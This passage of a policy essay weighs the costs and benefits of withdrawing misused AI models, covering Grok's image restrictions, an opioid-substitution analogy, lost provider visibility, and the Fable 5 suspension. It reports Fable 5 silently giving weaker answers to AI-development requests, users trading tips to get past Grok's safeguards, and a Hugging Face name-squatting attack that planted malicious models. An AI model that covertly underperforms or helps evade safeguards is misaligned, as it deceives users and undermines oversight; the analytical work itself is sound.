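Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no later count. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half between 25 December and 1 January to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. It also found that X's verified users, who pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the first restriction and almost all of them afterwards.

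These figures allow a rough estimate of the total fall. Suppose Grok had been posting 100 images, about 50 of them showing people in minimal attire. If paying users carried on at the same rate and everyone else stopped, Grok would now post 22 images, about two of them showing people in minimal attire, a fall of roughly 95% in such images. The true fall would be smaller if many people subscribed in order to continue, and larger if paying users lost interest.

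The restrictions probably don't explain the whole drop. A craze that Musk had set off with a joke might have faded within weeks anyway, and by then several governments had opened investigations. The share of revealing images had also dropped by the time X announced its second set of limits, so X may have changed Grok's safeguards before saying so. There was no similar service without restrictions to compare Grok with.

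Grok could still produce sexualized images after the new limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested it with requests that made clear the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. However, Grok's public account was no longer producing as many such images, according to the same Reuters report as carried in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

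So for several weeks the restrictions appeared to have mostly failed if judged by whether Grok could still produce such an image, but to have mostly worked if judged by the number of pictures on X.

AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X's public feed and found that the overwhelming majority of the material showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it far more explicit than anything the public account had posted. It could not tell how many of those users had come from X. If a tenth of the people making bikini pictures on X had moved to the app and started making explicit videos instead, the number of images would have fallen much further than the harm.

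A measure against all AI nudification tools would leave users fewer alternatives. The European Union's ban on these tools took effect in early December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce existing rules. The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still unresolved when she wrote.

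### Which models offenders use

If most offenders already run their own models, withdrawing a hosted one will do little to reduce risk. The available evidence shows that offenders use both hosted and self-run models, but not what share use each.

AI companies learn about misuse from the accounts on their own services. A company can't count criminals who use a rival's service or run a model at home. It also misses customers who hide their purpose, so its reports tend to describe careless or very active offenders.

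Security researchers can see some self-run models, but the SentinelOne and Censys study could examine only those reachable from the internet. A criminal who runs a model on a disconnected laptop does not appear in that study or in any company's records.

Publicly posted images are easier to count, and Oh's comparison indicates that a hosted service produced most of those she could see in early January 2026. Some users worked hard to keep using it. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a 404 Media report on people exchanging tips on Telegram for getting images out of Grok. This suggests that open image models served these users less well, at least at that time, presumably because Grok was easier to use or gave better results.

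Police could provide a better sample by recording which models they find on seized computers and in suspects' payment records. That sample would cover hosted and self-run models in the same cases, but it would still leave out offenders the police never catch.

### Harms that grow with volume and harms that need one success

With fraud, abusive images and mass intrusion into computer networks, each additional victim adds to the harm. If a withdrawal cuts the number of attempts by 90% and the remaining attempts are no more effective, harm falls by about 90%, even if every offender still has a copy of the model. A developer may be able to prevent most of this harm without eliminating the ability to cause it, by ending free use, limiting the number of agents a customer can run, or stopping the service from publishing results automatically.

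For some other harms, such as releasing a dangerous virus or shutting down a power grid, one success could be a catastrophe. If each of *N* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one is:

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one success in 1,000 attempts is almost certain. Cutting the number of attempts to 100 still leaves a 63% chance. Critics of withdrawals that leave copies in circulation have this case in mind, and they are right that reducing the number of attempts does little to prevent the first disaster.

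Now suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success. A thousand attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 0.1%, so cutting attempts by 90% removes about 90% of the risk, as it does for fraud. Fewer attempts can therefore reduce the risk roughly in proportion even when a harm needs only one success, as long as all the attempts together are unlikely to produce one.

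The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. That is probably false for the most serious harms, where a few trained teams may account for nearly all the risk. Those teams are also the most likely to own suitable computers, and they don't need an audience or a thousand agents. A copy running on a home computer at 15 tokens a second could give them more than a million tokens of advice a day.

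For such a team, closing the hosted service helps only if the copy is worse at the steps the team can't manage alone, or if defenders use the delay. A developer should therefore test the best available copy on those steps, in the compressed form people can run, before relying on a withdrawal to prevent a catastrophe. The developer would learn very little from counting how many users have left.

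## When withdrawal increases risk

A copy without safeguards can be more useful to a criminal than the hosted model was, so the skilled criminals in the worked example could do more harm after a withdrawal than before it. Withdrawal can also increase risk because the provider stops seeing misuse, defenders lose a tool, and an attacker can claim the model's name if the developer deletes its account on a sharing site.

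### Users who move to something worse

In one well-measured case, a restriction on the opioid painkiller OxyContin seems to have pushed people towards a more dangerous substitute. Purdue Pharma designed the pill to release its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed or dissolved it to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush, and in August it stopped supplying the original to pharmacies.

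Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. American heroin deaths had been fairly steady since 1999, but over the same period they rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

Alpert and colleagues compared states because the two trends could have coincided by chance. If the new pill had contributed to the rise in heroin deaths, its effect should have been largest where many people had misused the old one. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed almost the same path in states with high and low misuse, but from 2011 they rose faster in the high-misuse states. The researchers estimate that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, and that the new pill may explain up to 80% of the national rise between 2010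 and 2013.

An earlier study of OxyContin's reformulation found no net change in overdose deaths, although the estimate is imprecise. A later study, Powell and Pacula's *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021), found a worse result and concludes that the reformulation stimulated illegal drug markets. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that total overdose deaths up to 2017 rose more where misuse had been high, with fentanyl contributing from about 2013.

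Only a minority of users may have switched to heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33% had replaced it with other drugs and 70% of those, or about 23% of the whole sample, had chosen heroin. Even a small share of users switching can cancel the benefit of a restriction if the substitute is dangerous enough. In the earlier formula, if people who give up do no harm, total harm rises once the substitute is more than 1/*d* times as harmful as the original. That threshold is about 4.3 times when 23% switch and 1.11 times when 90% do.

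Other researchers dispute how much the new pill mattered. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, found that most opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, not OxyContin. Total shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011, and that date fitted the later rise in illegal-opioid deaths better than the date of the new pill. But when they measured shipments by strength instead of number of tablets, the peak came in late 2012 and fitted worse than the date of the new pill. Either way, deaths from illegal drugs rose after a legal supply became harder to misuse or harder to get, and the dispute is mainly about which restriction caused the rise.

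The comparison with AI fails in several respects. Addiction drives people to find a replacement quickly, while someone who used a chatbot to harass a neighbour can stop. Heroin is more lethal than the pill it replaced, and it mostly kills the person who takes it. A crude AI model is usually less dangerous to other people than a good one, so a substitute has to be both capable and unguarded to increase the risk. Purdue also replaced the old pill with one that still relieved pain, so most patients had no reason to look elsewhere. In that respect, the change was more like repairing a model's safeguards than withdrawing the model.

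The need to measure total harm does carry over to AI models. If Purdue had counted only OxyContin misuse, its new pill would have looked like a clear success. Withdrawing a model looks like a success in the same way if the provider counts only misuse of that model.

Some evidence suggests that AI users looked for replacements after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes developers and businesses reconsidering their dependence on American models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 a day after the suspension. But users had started moving to Chinese models earlier. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that these models handled 61% of the platform’s tokens in February. Neither article separates misusers from other users.

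Withdrawal may also backfire less when a model's safeguards have failed, which is when developers tend to consider withdrawing it. Someone who already knows how to get past the safeguards gains little extra freedom from an unguarded copy. His main gain is that nobody can close his account.

### Misuse that the provider can no longer see

Closing accounts requires knowing what people are doing with them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models can reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion. The argument has three steps:

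1. People who lose access still want what the model could do.
2. If they have no approved alternative, they turn to informal channels, foreign providers or illegal suppliers.
3. Regulators and companies can audit less of what happens there, so much of the risk remains but is harder to see.

Gomes supports the second step with cases of people evading restrictions. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisation suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools it had banned.

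These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not what share of them do. The survey also fits the third step badly, because an employee who secretly uses a public chatbot is hidden from the employer but not from the company that runs the chatbot. Gomes also points to the two million models on Hugging Face and to programs that make them easy to run at home. People could freely download most of those models, so their spread is poor evidence that restrictions lead people to hide their use.

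The argument is stronger for hosted models than for the open ones Gomes writes about. A developer already can't see how people use an open model at home, so it loses little information by deleting the download page. A provider that closes a hosted model loses the ability to examine requests to it, ban accounts and tell the police.

Withdrawing a hosted model can increase unnoticed misuse, depending on how much the provider was catching. Suppose 1,000 people misuse the model and the provider notices 30% of them, so 700 go unnoticed. If more than 700 switch to private copies after the withdrawal, where nobody notices misuse, more people go unnoticed than before.

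| Share who switch to private copies | Misusers noticed | Misusers unnoticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 90% | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The provider loses all its visibility in every case, but the number of unnoticed misusers rises only if the share who switch is larger than the share the provider was missing. With *v* for the share it noticed, the condition is:

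**d > 1 − v**

A provider with poor monitoring therefore loses little oversight by withdrawing a model. A provider that catches 80% of misusers misses 20%, so withdrawal would leave more of them unnoticed if more than 20% switched to a substitute. This calculation assumes that people run every substitute privately, but a company that hosts a substitute may still notice misusers who move to it.

Detecting misuse also has to lead to action that prevents harm. If a provider only bans the 300 people it catches, and they switch to private copies, its monitoring achieves little. If it warns intended victims or helps police identify a gang, losing that monitoring is more serious. The provider can keep its old records for investigators after a shutdown, but it will learn nothing about new plans.

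Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and that the result depends on the alternatives. A monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more people where their use can be audited. Similarly, during the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic could still monitor anyone who fell back on Opus 4.8. Gomes would prefer to build controls into AI chips, which might restore some visibility of private copies. But chips already in use would run for years with few or no such controls.

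### Defenders who lose the model

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company needed to work out quickly what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find which passwords and access keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

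Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. An investigator has to show the model real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house, something it describes as a second benefit. Neither Hugging Face nor Fortune (2026) names the models that refused.

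The case is mainly evidence about safeguards, because nobody had withdrawn those models. It also bears on withdrawal, because a shutdown would have left the investigators in the same position, with an attack under way and no access to the models they had planned to use. They recovered because a capable open model was available and they had the equipment and skill to run it, both of which a small hospital probably lacks.

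The case also shows a benefit of copies surviving a withdrawal. If Z.ai had deleted GLM-5.2 a week before the attack, a saved copy would have helped Hugging Face just as it would have helped a criminal. Hugging Face has an interest in telling this story because its business depends on open models, but it states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises testing a capable model and having it ready on your own machines before an incident.

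The suspension of Mythos 5 in June took a model from defenders more directly. AI Central's *Grounded*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic had limited the Mythos line to organisations managing critical infrastructure. If that screening worked, almost everyone who lost access was a defender, and most attackers were unaffected because they had never had access. The government worried that the screening had not worked.

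Losing Mythos 5 for two weeks may still have done little damage. Developers have fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects, which suggests that too few people are available to fix them. Two more weeks of searching would mostly have added to the backlog of unfixed flaws. An organisation under attack would have lost far more, because it could not wait for the model to return before investigating.

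### A deleted name that someone else can claim

Taking a model off a sharing site can create a new security weakness. Models on Hugging Face are identified by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name, and many programs use this combined name to download models automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again. An attacker can then upload a harmful file under the old model's name for those programs to download. The file can contain code as well as weights, so loading it may give the attacker control of the machine.

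The team tested this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which both offered customers models from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded altered models, and gained access to the services' machines that ran those models. They removed the harmful code afterwards. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

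In the simplest case, users have some warning because their programs stop working when the model disappears. A replacement is harder to notice after a transfer. When one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and programs fetch the stranger's file with no interruption visible to users.

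Unit 42 recommends three precautions for people who use models:

- Request one exact version of a model, so that a program does not automatically accept whatever is newest under that name.
- Keep a checked copy in storage the organisation controls.
- Search existing software for references to names that have become available.

Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have gone and stops customers deploying them.

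A developer withdrawing a model can prevent this problem by deleting the files but keeping the account, ideally with a notice explaining the withdrawal. Hugging Face could also permanently retire the names of deleted accounts. The risk is therefore a poor reason to leave a dangerous model online, but it does justify taking time over the deletion, because the people most exposed are lawful users whose software still uses the old name.

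### When a narrower measure does better

The other three drawbacks are harder to avoid. They are most likely to outweigh the benefit when nearly all misusers will switch to a capable model with weaker safeguards, when the provider was catching many of them and acting on what it found, or when defenders rely on the model and have no good replacement. In the worked example, the withdrawal removed 10.8 units of harm a year, or 6.3 if the criminals found an unguarded copy. It would have increased total harm if defenders had been using the model to prevent more harm than the withdrawal removed.

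The case for withdrawing a model is stronger when most misusers are casual and the model offers attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Even then, a developer can often get much of the benefit from one of the smaller responses that O'Brien and colleagues list.

Repairing a safeguard keeps people on a service the provider can monitor. Fable 5's new classifier does this, although subscribers disliked having some requests sent to a weaker model, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026). If the repair blocks too much legitimate work, it can drive lawful users to open models, though more slowly than a shutdown would.

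Users also need to know when a restriction applies to them. At launch, Fable 5 was set to give weaker answers, without notice, to requests it classified as work on developing leading AI models. Developers found out within hours. AI Central reports that Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to show users whenever the restriction applied, but kept the restriction. A hidden limit on security work would be worse, because an investigator might trust a poor analysis during an attack.

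Limiting access to approved users avoids much of the harm to defenders. After the July intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and helped its staff use OpenAI's models to strengthen their defences, but Hugging Face had already investigated the attack with GLM-5.2. To help during an attack, a provider has to approve hospitals, utilities and software maintainers in advance, and keep their access open when it closes the model to everyone else. It also has to vet them well, or the programme may let an attacker in.

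## What a leaky withdrawal says and the precedent it sets

A provider may have reason to withdraw a model even if doing so would prevent very little harm. People who defend such a withdrawal make three claims: that it expresses a judgement about the model, that it ends the provider's own part in the harm, and that it changes what developers do later. Any one of these can be true without the others. A company that closes an API without giving a reason ends its own part in the harm but expresses very little about the model. A withdrawal order may lead other developers to test their models more carefully even if everyone misusing the model evades it.

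### A withdrawal as a public judgement

Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, distinguishes using law to control behaviour directly from using it to make a statement. He thinks legal statements make most sense as attempts to change social norms, the shared attitudes that lead people to approve or disapprove of what others do. A ban on littering, for example, may make people ashamed to litter even where the police never enforce it.

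A norm can influence people whom technical measures can't reach. After a sharing site deletes a tool for making fake sexual images, a teenager who has a copy can still use it. But if the deletion helps convince his classmates that such images are abuse rather than a joke, he may be less willing to make one or show it to anyone.

Sunstein also argues that governments should not make a statement through law if doing so has bad consequences, however noble the statement seems. *Expressive Theories of Law*, an overview, goes further and finds such theories unpersuasive. It notes that if policy aims to satisfy people's preferences, a government's words matter only through their effects. On either view, the practical question about a leaky withdrawal is who will behave differently after hearing about it.

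Groups will interpret a withdrawal differently. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law depends on social influence and on their commitments to the groups they belong to. Parents and teachers may take the deletion of an image tool as confirmation that it was harmful, while members of a forum for stripping safeguards from models may take it as a reason to save and share the files.

People also need to know what judgement a withdrawal expresses. When the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, its letter gave no details of the danger. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, couldn't tell whether officials were attacking Anthropic in particular or were extremely hawkish about national security. He had some reason to wonder, because the government had already classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after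 the company refused the Pentagon access for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. An order that people can read as either a safety warning or a punishment won't do much to change safety norms.

A more serious objection is that a public gesture can make people feel safer than they are. In the earlier waterworks example, operators who repaired 20% of the remaining sites each month left 512 of 1,000 exposed after three months. If news of the withdrawal leads them to relax and repair only 10% a month, 729 are still exposed, so the withdrawal delays the attackers but leaves them 217 more targets.

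The news could also have the opposite effect. If it alarms operators into repairing 30% a month, only 343 sites are still exposed. Operators have more reason to hurry if the announcement lists the surviving copies and the software at risk than if it says only that the company has removed a dangerous model, which could encourage them to relax.

A symbolic withdrawal can also replace effective action. A minister who has announced the end of an image generator may feel less pressure to pay for staff who get abusive pictures taken down, although victims whose pictures are already online need those staff more than they need the withdrawal. This is a good reason not to treat the withdrawal as sufficient, but it counts against the withdrawal itself only if officials would otherwise have taken the more useful action.

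### Ending the provider's own part in the harm

A provider that keeps a dangerous model running can offer a familiar excuse:

1. If the provider stops supplying the model, misusers will get equally good help elsewhere.
2. So stopping would not reduce the harm.
3. Supplying the model is wrong because of the harm only if stopping would reduce it.
4. So it is not wrong to go on supplying the model.

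In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examines this kind of excuse. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. A hired killer or a guard at a Nazi gas chamber could give the same excuse. Most people would reject it in those cases, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He also says that one person's refusal can affect others, because "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

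The excuse is often false, because some misusers give up and others are less effective with a substitute. A provider may reply that the difference is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, yet the villagers have nothing left for lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, a company that hosts 1% of a fraud gang's traffic can't treat its contribution as zero just because no victim would notice if the company stopped.

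The bean story doesn't support withdrawing a model if other companies would immediately take on all of the gang's traffic. Even then, withdrawal may have side effects that reduce harm. Glover's scientist could do useful research instead of weapons work, and refusing on principle might lower his colleagues' opinion of that work. An AI company could move its engineers and computers to something better, though it might just as easily use them to build a more dangerous model.

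Glover thinks people often underrate one such side effect, which he calls a spiral. The more people do something, the more others join them, as when a falling currency loses buyers and so falls further. One company's withdrawal could start a spiral by making it easier for the next company to withdraw. In the earlier example with four equally capable hosted models, the first three withdrawals removed no harm and the fourth removed 7.6 units. If the first company thinks there is a 5% chance that its example will lead all the others to withdraw, its withdrawal removes an expected 0.38 units.

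Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that such small chances should count when the stakes are high. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe, one would happen fairly soon, because there are many reactors and each has many parts. But this argument applies only if there is a real chance of making a difference. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist's refusal may influence nobody, and the same is true of a small hosting company that withdraws a model without anyone noticing.

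Parfit also argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no difference to the harm. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, since he would have died from the other's bullet, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. For Parfit, the people responsible are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed. Two companies that each supply a criminal with everything he needs are in the same position as the two gunmen.

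The answer under Parfit's test is less obvious when one company has published its weights and can't get them back. Suppose company A publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and company B hosts an equally capable one. If B would have run its model anyway, the victims would have been safe only if both companies had acted differently, so the companies share responsibility.

But suppose B would have kept its model private if A had not published, and opened it only so that hospitals could defend themselves against people using A's model. This resembles another of Parfit's cases, in which X gives a man poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y, who knows this, saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the man first, without pain. Parfit holds that X alone is responsible and that Y did the right thing. B could make the same defence if its model actually helps the hospitals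 and doesn't make the attacks worse. OpenAI's policy of allowing weaker safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model rests on similar reasoning. Outsiders will find it hard to verify such a defence, because any company can claim that it would have held back if its rival had.

Glover and Parfit disagree about a provider whose withdrawal of a model would have no good effects. Parfit allows that supplying the model may still be wrong, but Glover would accept the excuse that withdrawing it makes no difference. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that a brave person may let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer when someone refuses to take part in a wrong. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer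 to free the rest if the traveller shoots one. If he refuses in order to preserve his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

This objection is strongest when defenders rely on the withdrawn model and attackers have an equally good copy. Withdrawal then ends the provider's own part in the attacks but leaves hospitals less able to resist them. If lawful users can switch as easily as criminals, withdrawal does little harm, and Parfit's argument is a good enough reason to stop. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, adds that some people value fairness even when unfairness burdens nobody. On that view, a company that keeps selling while its rivals give up the same business does something wrong, even if the misusers would have found other help.

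Withdrawing a model can't undo the developer's earlier part in the harm. Parfit counts an act as harming someone even if it is only a remote cause, as long as the harm would not have happened without it. A developer that publishes weights and deletes them a month later stops distributing copies but remains a cause of what people do with the ones they already have. It therefore has a reason to also warn likely victims or pay for repairs.

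### What a withdrawal teaches other developers

The third reason for a leaky withdrawal is that it gives developers an incentive to make their next models safer. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of having to withdraw its next model, which would cost it $80 million. It could spend $15 million on safety work that reduces the chance to 5%. The expected saving is:

**(0.30 − 0.05) × $80 million = $20 million**

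The safety work is therefore worth $5 million more to the developer than it costs. This would be true even if every capability of the model leaked on its first day, because the developer would still lose revenue from the withdrawal and earns nothing from leaked copies. A withdrawal can therefore reduce the risk from later models even if it doesn't reduce the risk from the current one.

Leaks may even make the threat of withdrawal a stronger incentive for developers. If customers can easily switch to a leaked copy or a rival's model, they are less likely to wait for the original to return, so a withdrawal costs the developer more. The same substitutes also make withdrawal less useful against criminals.

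The incentive depends on the figures, which are invented. The table varies them one or two at a time, with money in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Chance of withdrawal without the safety work | Chance with it | Cost of a withdrawal | Expected saving | Gain after paying 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 5% | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| Withdrawals are rare | 12% | 2% | 80 | 8 | −7 |
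| Most customers move to the developer's other models | 30% | 5% | 40 | 10 | −5 |
| Officials often withdraw carefully tested models too | 30% | 15% | 80 | 12 | −3 |
| Any flaw leads to withdrawal, and every model has one | 100% | 100% | 80 | 0 | −15 |

In the last two rows, developers have less reason to invest in safety because doing so no longer protects them. A harsher policy can therefore encourage less investment in safety than a moderate policy that distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

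The threat also works poorly on a developer that gives its model away. Microsoft had no subscriptions to lose when it deleted WizardLM-2. If withdrawal is costly for developers of hosted models but not for developers of open ones, some may publish their weights, which would make every later withdrawal leakier. But money isn't the only motive. *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (Rasmusen, 2015) observes that nobody believes people obey the law only because of penalties, and a developer may want to avoid a public withdrawal for the sake of its reputation or its staff.

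### Promises and criticism after the Fable 5 suspension

When the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced four commitments:

- Government partners will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
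- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share new safeguards for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on threats before the public does.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide what it calls a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
- It will work with officials and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

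It also started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

This is roughly what the deterrence argument predicts, since a company that had just lost its newest product for 19 days promised work that should make another suspension less likely. But Anthropic says the commitments combine new proposals with work it was already doing, including nearly two years of tests with the government, and it doesn't separate the two. It also made the promises on the day the controls ended, so they may have been among the conditions for getting Fable 5 back. The announcement gives no budget, amount of computing power or deadline, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether Anthropic has kept its word.

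Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch. The Information, as cited by The Decoder, reported that Anthropic had worked with the government to find flaws and that officials raised no objection when it announced the release. If that is right, another developer could conclude that careful preparation offers little protection against such an order.

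Officials gave a different account of Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. According to The Free Press, the administration also claimed that Anthropic was unwilling to make the necessary repairs, which the company disputes. If the officials' account is right, the lesson for other developers is to do what officials ask, which could make models safer, but only if officials ask for the right things.

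OpenAI was next, agreeing to the government's request to preview GPT-5.6 with selected partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Nairametrics' *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access* (2026). The Decoder reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

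OpenAI may have agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But the government had already asked developers, in an executive order earlier in June, to offer advanced models for voluntary review, so OpenAI might have done this anyway. In TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman says extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objects to the government picking the customers. OpenAI also said the arrangement should not become permanent, because it would keep the models from security professionals, among others. The episode is stronger evidence that developers learned from the suspension to seek approval than that they learned to build safer models.

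In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument is that every company's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so if one narrow jailbreak justifies a withdrawal, every new model could be withdrawn. The last row of the table describes this situation, in which safety work does not reduce a developer's losses.

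Anthropic warned about what would happen if the government applied the standard across the industry, which it never did. The government restored both of Anthropic's models within three weeks and let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 more broadly in July. So the industry didn't halt, but this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the standard itself.

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in The Free Press that an order of this kind "could cripple AI progress in the U.S. and around the world". He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, and said it was debatable how dangerous a partly jailbroken Fable 5 could be.

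The deterrence example shows how a threat of withdrawal could slow progress even if it works as intended. A developer that does the safety work pays $15 million and still faces an expected loss of $4 million, from a 5% chance of losing $80 million. It will release a model only if it expects to earn more than $19 million from it. Without the threat, it would have released models that earned less. The threat is meant to keep the dangerous ones among these off the market, but it also keeps off some that are useful and harmless. Cowen's criticism is strongest if officials can't tell which models are dangerous.

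### Whether an ill-founded withdrawal weakens the next one

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Transformer describes the precedent more bluntly, as a rule that developers now need the government's permission to release such a model. The order is a precedent in the everyday sense that it sets expectations about what officials will do next time.

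A mistaken withdrawal makes later ones less informative. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous and officials withdraw eight of the dangerous ones. If they also withdraw two of the 90 harmless models, eight of the 10 withdrawn models are dangerous, and a waterworks should take a withdrawal seriously. If they instead withdraw 18 harmless models, only eight of the 26 withdrawn models (31%) are dangerous. A withdrawal then deserves much less attention, and an operator with a small budget may reasonably ignore it.

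A withdrawal that looks arbitrary can also push lawful users towards models that nobody can withdraw. Lawfare argues that the suspension of Fable 5 caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair, even though the government reversed the suspension. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. Both companies were promoting their own business, and their statements don't show how many customers moved.

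If many lawful customers do move to open models, the next withdrawal of a hosted model will affect fewer people. These customers will also pay for hosting services, guides and software that make open models easier to run. Misusers can use these too, so they may have better substitutes for the withdrawn model.

In the short run, the suspension may have made another withdrawal easier. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and OpenAI accepted limits without an order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not companies, will decide when a model is too dangerous. But it calls the existing rules wholly inadequate, and says that without a proper law officials have to improvise with export controls and supply chain designations. The government can therefore gain power to stop a model while losing the trust that makes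 people heed its warnings.

Some critics of the June order accept that governments should be able to withdraw models. Brad Carson, head of the AI safety group Public First, told CNN that recalling dangerous AI products was appropriate, but called the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", according to Nairametrics. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

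Such a process would help with both credibility and deterrence. If officials published the standard in advance, developers would know which safety work protects them. If officials also explained each order and said what would lift it, the public could tell whether the order was about a dangerous model or a political quarrel. When an explanation would reveal an unrepaired flaw, officials could instead show the evidence to an independent reviewer, who would publish only whether it justified the order.

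## Liability after a withdrawal that leaks

A developer may also withdraw a model because it fears lawsuits. But withdrawal doesn't cancel liability for harm that has already happened, and victims may still sue the developer over what people do with surviving copies. A careless withdrawal can give them another ground for suing.

Victims would have different complaints depending on when the harm happened. If someone used Tern in an attack in March, before its developer knew of the danger, the victim's complaint would be that the developer had released an unsafe model. If the developer learned of the danger in mid-April but left the API open until May, a victim of an attack in between could complain that the developer kept supplying a model it knew to be dangerous. Anyone harmed through a copy after the API closed could complain that the developer had let the weights leak or had done too little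 about the copies.

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The many cases Bexis (2024) lists on a blog for defence lawyers concern things like forklifts, tyres and firearms. A victim would probably have to persuade a court to treat a model as a product before any of the American rules below applied.

### American duties to warn and to recall

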